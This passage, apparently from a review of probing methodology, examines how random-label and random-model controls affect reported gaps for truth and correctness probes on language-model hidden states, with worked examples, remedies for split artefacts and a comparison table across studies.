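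The three researchers use the same probe and hidden states, but the first would probably report an excellent probe, the second a doubtful one and the third a failure. Splitting the data by city would lower the second researcher's control score to 0.50 and make the gap 0.45, provided the real score stayed at 0.95. Readers therefore can't interpret a gap unless the report also states what kind of unit received each random label and how the data was split.

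Normalizing doesn't solve this. For a plain shuffle, the normalized gap is 2R − 1, so it still ranks probes by accuracy alone. The normalized gap is also very unstable when the control score is near its ceiling. With R at 0.95, it is 0.17 for a control score of 0.94, −0.25 for 0.96 and −4 for 0.99.

Even the sign of a gap can depend on the control. On a task about judging causes, a probe in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* had an AUROC of 0.524. Its gap was −0.021 against one random label per position and 0.042 against labels shuffled within each position. The probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.053 across five folds, so neither gap is clearly different from zero.

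When a researcher probes many layers, the gap also depends on whether the control score is averaged over all layers or taken from the best one. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports real AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 for probes that predict whether a model answers medical questions correctly. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. At the best layer, it averaged 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and writing style, and reached 0.622 in one of them. For a real score of 0.74, the gap is 0.25 with the all-layer average and 0.18 with the best-layer average. The best-layer average is the fair comparison if the real score also comes from the best layer.

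### Below one half on labels that a probe cannot read

A control with two balanced labels can score well below 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing. Such scores came up in a 2024 forum discussion of the experiments that put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about cities. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, used about 1,500 statements from *cities* and as many from its negated version. He trained logistic regressions on 80% of each set and tested them on the rest. For comparison, he repeated the experiment on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B in which he had shuffled the weights within each parameter. Shuffling erases what the model learned in training but preserves many statistical properties of the weights.

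A probe for truth scored below 50% on the scrambled network. A score of about 50% would be expected, because the network had no knowledge of geography. This control randomizes the model rather than the labels, but the probe is in much the same position as with random labels, since it has nothing relevant to read. A commenter asked how the score could be so low, because a probe trained on noise should learn to give the more common answer and be right at least half of the time. The commenter added that this would be true if the data were plentiful and the training and test statements were independent. Marks concluded that they were not independent, and said he saw people split small datasets this way all the time.

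The example in the discussion was India. Suppose ten statements name India, five of them true and five false, and a random split puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. The probe can't detect truth, but it can detect the word "India", and it gives whichever answer was more common for India in training. There are 45 ways to choose the two test statements:

- In 25 of them, one test statement is true and the other false. The training set has four of each, so the probe has no majority to follow. Whichever answer it gives for India, it gets one of the two right and scores 0.5.
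- In 10 of them, both test statements are true. The training set then has three true statements and five false ones, so the probe answers "false" twice and scores 0.
- In the other 10, both test statements are false. The training majority is "true", and the probe again scores 0.

The average is 25/45 × 0.5, or 0.28. The rule never scores above one half, because when the training set has more true statements than false ones, the test set has fewer.

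In Marks's data the balance was exact because each statement had a negated partner that named the same country and had the opposite label. A probe that recognized the combination of city and country but ignored "not" would do even worse than the India rule, because about four in five test statements had their partner in training and the probe would get all of those wrong. A logistic regression could learn such patterns, since recurring names were among the few regularities available.

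The effect is strongest when the test set is a single statement. Holding out one true statement about India leaves four true and five false ones, so predicting the majority label is always wrong. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, trace this observation to Kohavi (1995), who noted that a majority rule scores 0% on balanced data when each item is held out in turn.

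Ordinary classifiers can also score below chance on random labels. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) generated random features and labels, held out one item at a time and pooled the predictions. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23, although random forests and a nearest-neighbour method came close to chance at 0.48. Logistic regression's predictions tend towards the average training label, which is slightly lower when the held-out label is 1. Larger test sets weakened the effect. A dummy rule that deliberately exploited the bias by returning the negative of the average training label had an AUROC of 1.00 with one item held out and 0.55 with 100 held out of 250 to 300.

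With a single training and test set, the average training label shifts every score equally, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. The India effect can still lower AUROC, because it shifts only the statements about India. Scores below one half may also have other causes, such as a wording cue that is associated with the opposite label in the test data.

### How a low control inflates selectivity

When the control accuracy C is 0.28, a probe with a real accuracy of 0.95 has a selectivity of 0.67. Even a perfect probe would have a selectivity of only 0.50 if C were 0.50. A useless probe with an accuracy of 0.50 would have a selectivity of 0.22 instead of zero when C is 0.28. Dividing selectivity by 1 − C makes this inflation hard to see for the good probe, whose score rises only from 0.90 to 0.93 as C falls from 0.50 to 0.28, but the useless probe still scores 0.31 instead of zero. Dividing by C inflates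 the good probe's score much more, from 0.90 to 2.4.

The same split is unlikely to lower a good probe's real score as much as its control score, so the two errors probably don't cancel. A classifier with a strong signal relies little on accidental majorities, which are all a control has to rely on. Austin and colleagues compared ordinary leave-one-out testing with a corrected version on 49 public datasets. The correction raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81 but hardly changed the results where the classifier already did well. On some of the hardest datasets the uncorrected AUROC was 0, while no corrected AUROC was below 0.4.

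Raising every control score below 0.5 to 0.5 is a poor solution. Scores also fall below 0.5 by chance, and raising those while leaving the high scores alone biases the average upward. With 300 test statements, a control with an expected score of 0.5 would average about 0.51 after this adjustment.

### Remedies

The simplest way to avoid this bias in a statement-level control is to label each statement by an independent coin toss instead of shuffling a fixed number of "true" labels. The bias is usually small. With 1,500 statements, half labeled "true" and a fifth held out, a probe that always predicted the more common training label would average 0.48 accuracy on the held-out statements.

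Testing a scrambled model on the real truth labels requires changing the train/test split, because those labels are fixed and can't be reassigned by coin toss. Splitting by city works well for *cities* combined with its negations, since it keeps "Mumbai is in India" and "Mumbai is not in India" on the same side. Every country then has equal numbers of true and false statements in both the training and the test set. *Cities* alone has no negated statements, so a split by city can still leave India with a surplus of true statements in training and a shortage in the test set.

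Balancing the labels within each part also works better than randomizing, as a small example from Görgen and colleagues shows. A brain-imaging experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. If the measurements depend only on which trial came first, a classifier tested on each run in turn gets 0%, because the training runs always contain more of the opposite order. Choosing the order in each run at random would give an average of 50% over many experiments, but a single experiment would give 0% with probability 3/8, 75% with probability 1/2 and 100% with probability 1/8. Testing on two runs at a time, one with each order, gives 50% every time.

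Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the nuisance variable alone. For a truth probe, one could replace each hidden state with a code for the country and keep the split and classifier. A score far from 0.5 would reveal the problem without using the language model.

Austin and colleagues rebalance the training data by removing, for each held-out item, one random training item with the opposite label. This brought logistic regression on random data back to an AUROC of about 0.5. Making the folds as balanced as possible was not always enough, because the AUROC stayed below 0.45 when they held out five items at a time and the class proportions didn't divide evenly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids the problem in its within-position control by shuffling labels separately in each fold, so no label moves between the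 training and test data. It also trains on equal numbers of successes and failures from every fold.

A commenter on Marks's post suggested drawing the training and test sets with replacement from the full dataset, for example 500 training and 100 test statements from each of the two city datasets. The two sets are then independent, so a surplus in one no longer implies a shortage in the other. But with 500 draws from 1,500 statements, about 28% of the test statements would also be in training. A probe that memorized exact statements and guessed on the rest would score 0.64, so this remedy can make a control score too high.

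More data helps if it adds statements per name. With 100 statements about India and the same 80% training share, the majority rule's accuracy averages about 0.42, and with 1,000 it averages about 0.47. Adding cities in new countries would not change the result for India. Marks tried a larger set of 10,000 inputs, each a piece of generated text followed by two arbitrary words, mainly to check that accuracies far below 50% went away. But that dataset also lacked the exact balance by name, so size was not the only difference.

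### How precise a gap is

If the test statements are independent, a control with an expected accuracy of 0.5 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 0.029 for 300 statements. A real accuracy of 0.95 on the same number of statements has a standard error of 0.013, so a gap based on one control draw has a standard error of about 0.03, mostly from the control. Averaging ten draws of fresh labels reduces the control's standard error to about 0.009, and the real score becomes the larger source of error. These formulas apply to a single held-out test set. Görgen and colleagues note that accuracies from cross-validation don't follow the binomial distribution the formulas assume.

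If the control labels are fair coin tosses, one could subtract 0.5 instead of the measured control score, since measuring a known quantity only adds noise. In their border task, Liétard and colleagues averaged ten shuffles for each model and got control scores between 0.49 and 0.52. The language model BERT had slightly higher real accuracy than the older Word2Vec word vectors (0.856 against 0.849), but its control score was also higher (0.51 against 0.49), so Word2Vec had the higher selectivity (0.36 against 0.34). Subtracting 0.5 from both would have kept BERT ahead, though by too little to matter. Shuffling is still a useful check on the procedure, because a control mean far from 0.5 indicates a fault.

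Controls that give one label to each entity need more care because, as with the pairs in *cities*, a probe may get related statements right or wrong together. Suppose 300 test statements cover 75 cities, four statements each. In general, with m statements per city, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the probe's successes on two statements about the same city. With m = 4 and ρ = 1 the factor is 2, and the standard error at 0.5 rises from 0.029 to 0.058.

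A bootstrap by city avoids having to estimate ρ. The researcher draws 75 cities from the test set with replacement, takes all the statements about each, and computes the real score, the control score and the gap. After about 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the gaps estimates the standard error. Because both probes are scored on the same cities each time, this estimate also accounts for any tendency for them to make errors on the same cities.

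Resampling the test cities doesn't capture the variation due to the coin tosses. One assignment may label most Chinese cities "true", and a probe could learn this more easily than labels scattered evenly over countries. To measure this variation, the researcher has to toss new coins for all the cities and retrain the probe several times. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such repetitions for small sequence models. It shuffles whole sequences of labels, so labels from the same sequence stay together, and uses ten permutations across three model seeds. On a task with two labels, the control means stayed between 0.498 and 0.502.

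The spread across control draws is worth reporting alongside the mean. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, compared a control with random labels to one with random directions and found that they differed more in spread than in average score. He therefore measured each gap in units of its own control's spread. A gap of 0.10 is convincing if the control scores vary by 0.01 across draws, but much less so if they vary by 0.08.

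### Choosing the sign afterwards

Training with labels settles which end of a probe's direction counts as "true". Methods that use no labels can't settle this, so researchers often reverse all the answers if the accuracy turns out to be below 50%. This replaces a score C with the larger of C and 1 − C, and uses the test labels to do so. A control that is really guessing then scores above one half on average:

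0.5 + 0.029 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.52

with 300 test statements, and about 0.56 with 50. The reversal is much more damaging when a control is low for a systematic reason. The India control's zeros would turn into perfect scores, and its average would rise from 0.28 to 0.72. An artefact of the split would then look like memorization.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method of this kind. It looks for a truth direction by comparing the hidden states of contradictory answers, without being told which is correct. In one test of the method on the models UnifiedQA and GPT-J, untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets, after reversal where needed. Without reversal, the average would have been about 50%, because a random direction is as likely as its opposite. Reversing lucky guesses would explain only a few points of the difference, so many of the random directions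 must have separated true answers from false ones fairly well, whether or not they needed reversing. The same experiments found 20 directions at right angles to each other that were almost equally accurate.

The experimenter concluded that CCS beat untrained probes, though not by a huge margin. One of the method's developers replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. The experimenter was thinking of the plain gap (accuracy minus baseline), and the developer of the normalized gap, which divides the plain gap by one minus the baseline. For a probe with 0.95 accuracy, raising the baseline from 0.50 to 0.75 reduces the plain gap from 0.45 to 0.20, but the normalized gap only from 0.90 to 0.80.

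Random directions score quite differently when they are not reversed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used them as a control for probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. Over ten seeds, the AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models. The narrow spread around 0.5 is evidence that random directions did not separate the prompts. The average provides little evidence of this, because symmetry would put it near 0.5 whatever the activations contained.

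Studies of the same question often report the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers, so the test scores determine both the sign and the layer. Noël used this convention to score a direction built to contain no information about evaluation, and the direction reproduced a substantial part of the published results. A control should be allowed exactly the same choices as the real probe. If training fixed the real probe's sign, the control must also keep its sign, even when the control scores 0.28.

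## Gaps measured in studies of truth and correctness

Studies that report a score for random labels differ in what their probes predict. In some, the probe predicts whether statements supplied by the researchers are true, while in others it predicts whether the language model's own answers are correct. The model's own answers are harder to control for because researchers can't balance correct and incorrect ones in advance. A researcher can write one true and one false statement about Baghdad, but a model that has learned little about Iraq will get most questions about Baghdad wrong. A probe could then predict the errors just by detecting the topic.

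### Swapped labels in minimal pairs

Vicidomini ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 45 pairs of affirmative statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and currencies. He chose facts that the model could complete correctly by itself. His main measure is the direction along which the paired hidden states differ most, rather than a trained classifier. At layer 16, this direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.938 in five-fold cross-validation.

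Across his 200 within-pair shuffles, the best layer's score averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. Subtracting that average from the real score of 0.938 gives a gap of 0.350, whereas subtracting 0.5 would give 0.438. If the shuffled scores are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.046, and the real score is more than seven standard deviations above their mean, a distance that the p-value of 1/201 doesn't measure.

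The control average exceeds one half because the score for each shuffle is the highest from 29 layers. With 45 true and 45 false statements, any one layer's score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the layers varied independently, the best of 29 would average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The observed average of 0.588 is roughly what the best of eight independent layers would give.

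The label swaps do not move the axis, as Vicidomini proves in a lemma, and change only its sign and the scoring. A classifier trained on swapped labels would have much more freedom to fit noise. Vicidomini did train a logistic regression on the real labels, but the p-values he reports are for the axis.

| Data | Pairs | AUROC, axis | p, axis | AUROC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.005 | 0.989 |
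| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.005 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.005 | 0.841 |

CounterFact contains factual statements, many of them obscure. When Vicidomini had the model complete 200 of them, it gave the true answer for only 64. The p-value is still the same in all three rows. An AUROC of 0.638 would have been unremarkable on 45 pairs, where one shuffle in twenty exceeded 0.664, but chance scores vary less with 250 pairs. For the two larger sets, he lists p-values but no shuffled averages. If the amount by which the shuffled average exceeds 0.5 shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, that average would be about 0.54 for both sets, and the gaps between the real and shuffled scores would be about 0.25 and 0.10.

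The small gap on the mixed data is due more to the axis than to the model. Adding TruthfulQA lowered the axis's score by 0.154 and the logistic regression's by only 0.013, so most of the information about truth was still present, but no longer along a single line.

Even the large gap on the curated facts doesn't show that the axis detects truth. In a separate experiment, an axis fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. Like the early-layer probes on *cities*, that axis may have measured whether a subject and a predicate belong together. The curated pairs are all affirmative, so testing on them can't separate this property from truth.

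Vicidomini also tested whether combining information from all layers would beat the best single layer. Three classifiers that did this each beat all 100 shuffles, giving the minimum possible p-value of 0.0099. That test doesn't show whether a classifier improves on a simpler one, and their AUROCs differed from the best single layer's by −0.015, +0.015 and +0.019. He concluded that the extra layers add almost nothing.

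### Supplied answers to medical questions

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* also concerns the truth of supplied statements, although its data looks like question answering. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and paired each once with the correct answer and once with a wrong option. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite both versions in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinical note, and colloquial internet English. They then probed four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, none of which had produced the answers. Each model received a prompt asking whether the answer was medically correct, and the probe read the hidden state at the end of the question.

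The researchers trained logistic regressions on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100, keeping the right and wrong versions of each question in the same set. For the control, they shuffled the training labels and retrained. Comparing the real-label AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 with the all-layer shuffled average of 0.488 overstates the probes' advantage, partly because the real scores come from the best layer. That range also matches the four models' averages in an earlier evaluation, which tested the three non-textbook styles on all 500 questions, including the 400 used for training.

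In the next table, the real scores come only from held-out questions, and both columns use the best layer. Each figure is an average over the four models.

| Style | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.539 | 0.236 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.553 | 0.175 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.558 | 0.138 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.578 | 0.053 |

These gaps are approximate because the shuffled scores may come from the earlier evaluation. Even so, the probes score little better than the shuffled controls on clinical notes. The gap there is 0.03 to 0.07 for each model, and a single AUROC on 200 statements is uncertain by about that much in either direction.

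The control is also less precise than one might expect from 16 combinations of model and style. The paper lists one shuffled score for each combination, without a spread, and all four styles share the textbook training data, so the 16 scores may come from as few as four shuffles, one per model. The score for Qwen2.5-7B on the patient style may show how much a single shuffle matters. The best layer scored 0.497, so no layer reached one half. This would be very unlikely if the layers were independent, but one unlucky set of training labels can skew the probes at every layer in the same direction.

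The researchers infer from the shuffled average that the signal is "correctness-driven rather than spurious activation structure". That doesn't follow, because their data contains a superficial cue in the length of the answers. Claude tended to make the correct ones longer, and a classifier given only the number of words scored between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten held-out questions, about as well as the probes.

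The paper has better evidence from the original MedQA options, before any rewriting. Word count gave an AUROC of only 0.52 on these options, while probes trained and tested on them averaged 0.653, so the probes detect something besides length. But their 0.13 margin over word count is less than half the 0.29 gap between the textbook score and the shuffled average of 0.488.

A further experiment suggests that the rewriting itself helps the probes. The researchers tested the textbook-trained probes on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and the probes averaged 0.561. Rewriting 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA, but not the answers, made almost no difference (0.559). When Claude rewrote the answers as well, the probes scored 0.727 on the same 100 items. The rewriting may have helped by adding length, though the probes may also have picked up other features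 of Claude's writing.

On 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, the probes scored 0.695 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 on Llama-3-8B, against 0.606 and 0.542 on the two smaller models. Claude's phrasing of the questions cannot explain these scores, and neither can length, since word count was uninformative at 0.51. Claude did write the right and wrong claims, but the two differed by a minimal edit. Even without the shuffled labels, the scores are decent evidence that the larger models' hidden states carry some information about medical correctness.

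The probes in *Knowing Before Answering* predict whether five retrieved documents contain one answer to a question, no answer, or two conflicting answers, rather than whether a statement is true or a reply is correct. A gap can look larger on this task because it has three equally common labels. Shuffled accuracy is 0.33, so a perfect probe has a gap of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for two balanced labels.

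This study, too, has a more informative baseline than its label shuffle. A classifier that used only the words of the question and the documents reached an accuracy of 0.356, so individual words are weak predictors of the label. But the conflicting cases contain two copies of one document that differ only in the answer. A language model could represent the repetition without representing the conflict, and a classifier based on word counts would probably detect neither.

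### Correctness of a model's own answers

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) tries to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has answered trivia questions correctly. Its features come from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, so the method is closely related to hidden-state probes. The researchers permuted the correctness labels to rule out leakage, "such as the labels being known beforehand". Permuting the labels can't rule out leakage, because it would also break the link between the labels and any feature that had leaked them.

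The other checks in the study are more useful because they keep the real labels. Answer length, prompt length, final punctuation mark and number of digits each predicted correctness at close to chance, or weakly in the wrong direction, so none of these cues could explain a high score by itself.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* has the most thorough controls for correctness, although its label describes answers given after a hidden state was copied in from another run. For both of its position controls, the researchers reused the penalty on large weights that they had chosen for the corresponding real probe, which probably favours the real probes. If they had chosen the penalty separately for each control probe, the controls might have scored slightly higher, narrowing both gaps.

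### What other truth studies use for comparison

Azaria and Mitchell trained their network on five topics and tested it on a sixth. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the work, including the baselines, and obtained nearly the same results. Random labels are not among those baselines, which were:

- the same network trained on activations from BERT, an older language model, with an average accuracy of 0.543 in the reproduction;
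- prompts that showed the model three or five labeled examples and asked it to label a new statement, both with 0.54;
- a comparison of the probabilities the model gave to "true" when asked whether a statement was true or false, with 0.559.

The network averaged 0.828 with Llama 2 7B. Shuffled labels would have given a gap of about 0.33, slightly more than the 0.285 over BERT. The gap over BERT is more informative because BERT's classifier trained on the real labels and could have exploited any wording cues that carried over to new topics. It evidently gained very little from them.

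The BERT baseline does less to rule out plausibility as an explanation. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by substituting a random wrong term, which Servedio and colleagues illustrate with "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." Newer models may be better than BERT at recognizing such sentences as unlikely, which could account for part of the gap.

Azaria and Mitchell also tested the network on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself. In the reproduction, the network had an AUROC of 0.772 using the last layer, against 0.609 for BERT, a gap of 0.163. In accuracy with the usual cut-off, the gap was 0.088 (0.641 against 0.552, with the gap calculated before rounding). The network gave most of these sentences high scores, and a cut-off chosen on separate validation data raised its accuracy to 0.726 and the gap to 0.158. Changing the metric or the cut-off nearly doubled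 the gap for the same probe and baseline.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, kept the real labels and randomized the language model. They trained four kinds of probe on 70% of a set of statements about animals and tested them on the other 30%. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four had an AUROC of 1.0. On a copy with random weights, logistic regression and a support vector machine (another linear classifier) scored 0.50, a neural network 0.52 and a mass-mean probe 0.58. They conclude that the probes can't construct a truth direction by themselves and that it must come from the model's training.

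This control addresses Hewitt and Liang's concern more directly than shuffled labels do, because it gives the probe a chance to learn the facts from the training labels. It doesn't show what the trained model contributes, which could be information about plausibility rather than truth. Tests on negated statements give some indication of which it is. When Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes beat chance on only four of six topics for the same Llama model, but on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

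Marks and Tegmark's work relies heavily on transfer between datasets and on changing hidden states to see how the output responds. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) examined transfer from affirmative to negated statements and found that representing truth takes two dimensions. Successful transfer to facts outside the training set can't be explained by memorized training labels, so a random-label control would add little. The control would still help show how much of a modest transfer score comes from choosing the best layer.

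*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order and translations, then retrained and tested probes on each altered version. The AUROC was at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements and fell as the wording became less familiar to the model. Because the paper reports the best layer for each model and type of probe, even a probe with nothing to detect would score somewhat above 0.5. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would measure this baseline and show whether the most heavily altered statements retain any signal.

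*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) uses random text instead of random labels. It measures how placing a passage before a statement changes the difference between the statement's true and false hidden states, and compares relevant passages with random characters, random words and unrelated articles. In the two larger of the four models, relevant passages usually rotated this difference more than the other text did. The comparison can show that a passage's content matters, but it doesn't test whether a probe detects truth.

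### Controls by entity and by template

Nobody seems to have published a gap for a truth probe with one random label per entity, such as one coin toss per city, or one per template. The nearest measurement is for positions in a chain of thought, where the label concerns whether the answer is successful. Kong and Li randomize labels by whole scenario, but their four labels don't mark statements as true or false.

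In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies et al. (2025) run a test that is close to a template-level control, but they don't assign labels at random. They trained probes to separate true statements from everything else, including false statements, statements from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), statements about invented names, and random vectors with the same mean and variance as real hidden states. They then relabeled one whole type as true, retrained the probes, and counted how many classifications changed. Relabeling the statements about invented names changed up to 40% of classifications in one domain, while relabeling fiction changed at most 8.2%. This measures how far the boundary moves when the definition of truth changes, whereas a control score would measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels for the types.

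Not having measured the entity-level gap matters little for balanced datasets like *cities*, but it matters more for datasets of a model's own answers. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a network scored much lower when each person's questions were all in either the training set or the test set, perhaps partly because it could no longer use what it had learned about which people the model tends to get wrong. Assigning one random label to each person would show whether the network can memorize people at all, and a lookup table of each person's error rate would show how much memorizing them helps.

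### The gaps side by side

The scores below are AUROCs unless otherwise noted. The controls differ too much to rank the probes by these scores. The rows with BERT or random weights use real labels and are included for comparison.

| Study and target | Model | Control | Real score | Control score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicidomini, supplied statements, curated | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Labels swapped within pairs | 0.938 | 0.588 | 0.350 |
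| Vicidomini, supplied statements, CounterFact | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Labels swapped within pairs | 0.792 | about 0.54 (estimate) | about 0.25 |
| Vicidomini, supplied statements, mixed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Labels swapped within pairs | 0.638 | about 0.54 (estimate) | about 0.10 |
| *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, supplied answers, four styles | Average of four models | Training labels shuffled | 0.63–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.05–0.24 |
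| Bao and colleagues, supplied statements | Llama-3.1-8B | Random model weights | 1.00 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.42–0.50 |
| Servedio and colleagues, supplied statements, accuracy | Llama 2 7B | BERT activations | 0.828 | 0.543 | 0.285 |
| Servedio and colleagues, model's own sentences | OPT-6.7B | BERT activations | 0.772 | 0.609 | 0.163 |
| *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, model's own answers after patching | LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | One random label per position | 0.836, 0.796 | 0.615, 0.599 | 0.221, 0.197 |
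| *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, model's own answers after patching | LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Labels shuffled within each position | 0.836, 0.796 | 0.552, 0.532 | 0.284, 0.263 |
| *Knowing Before Answering*, state of the evidence, three labels, accuracy | 13 models | Labels shuffled | 0.69–0.91 | 0.33 | 0.36–0.58 |
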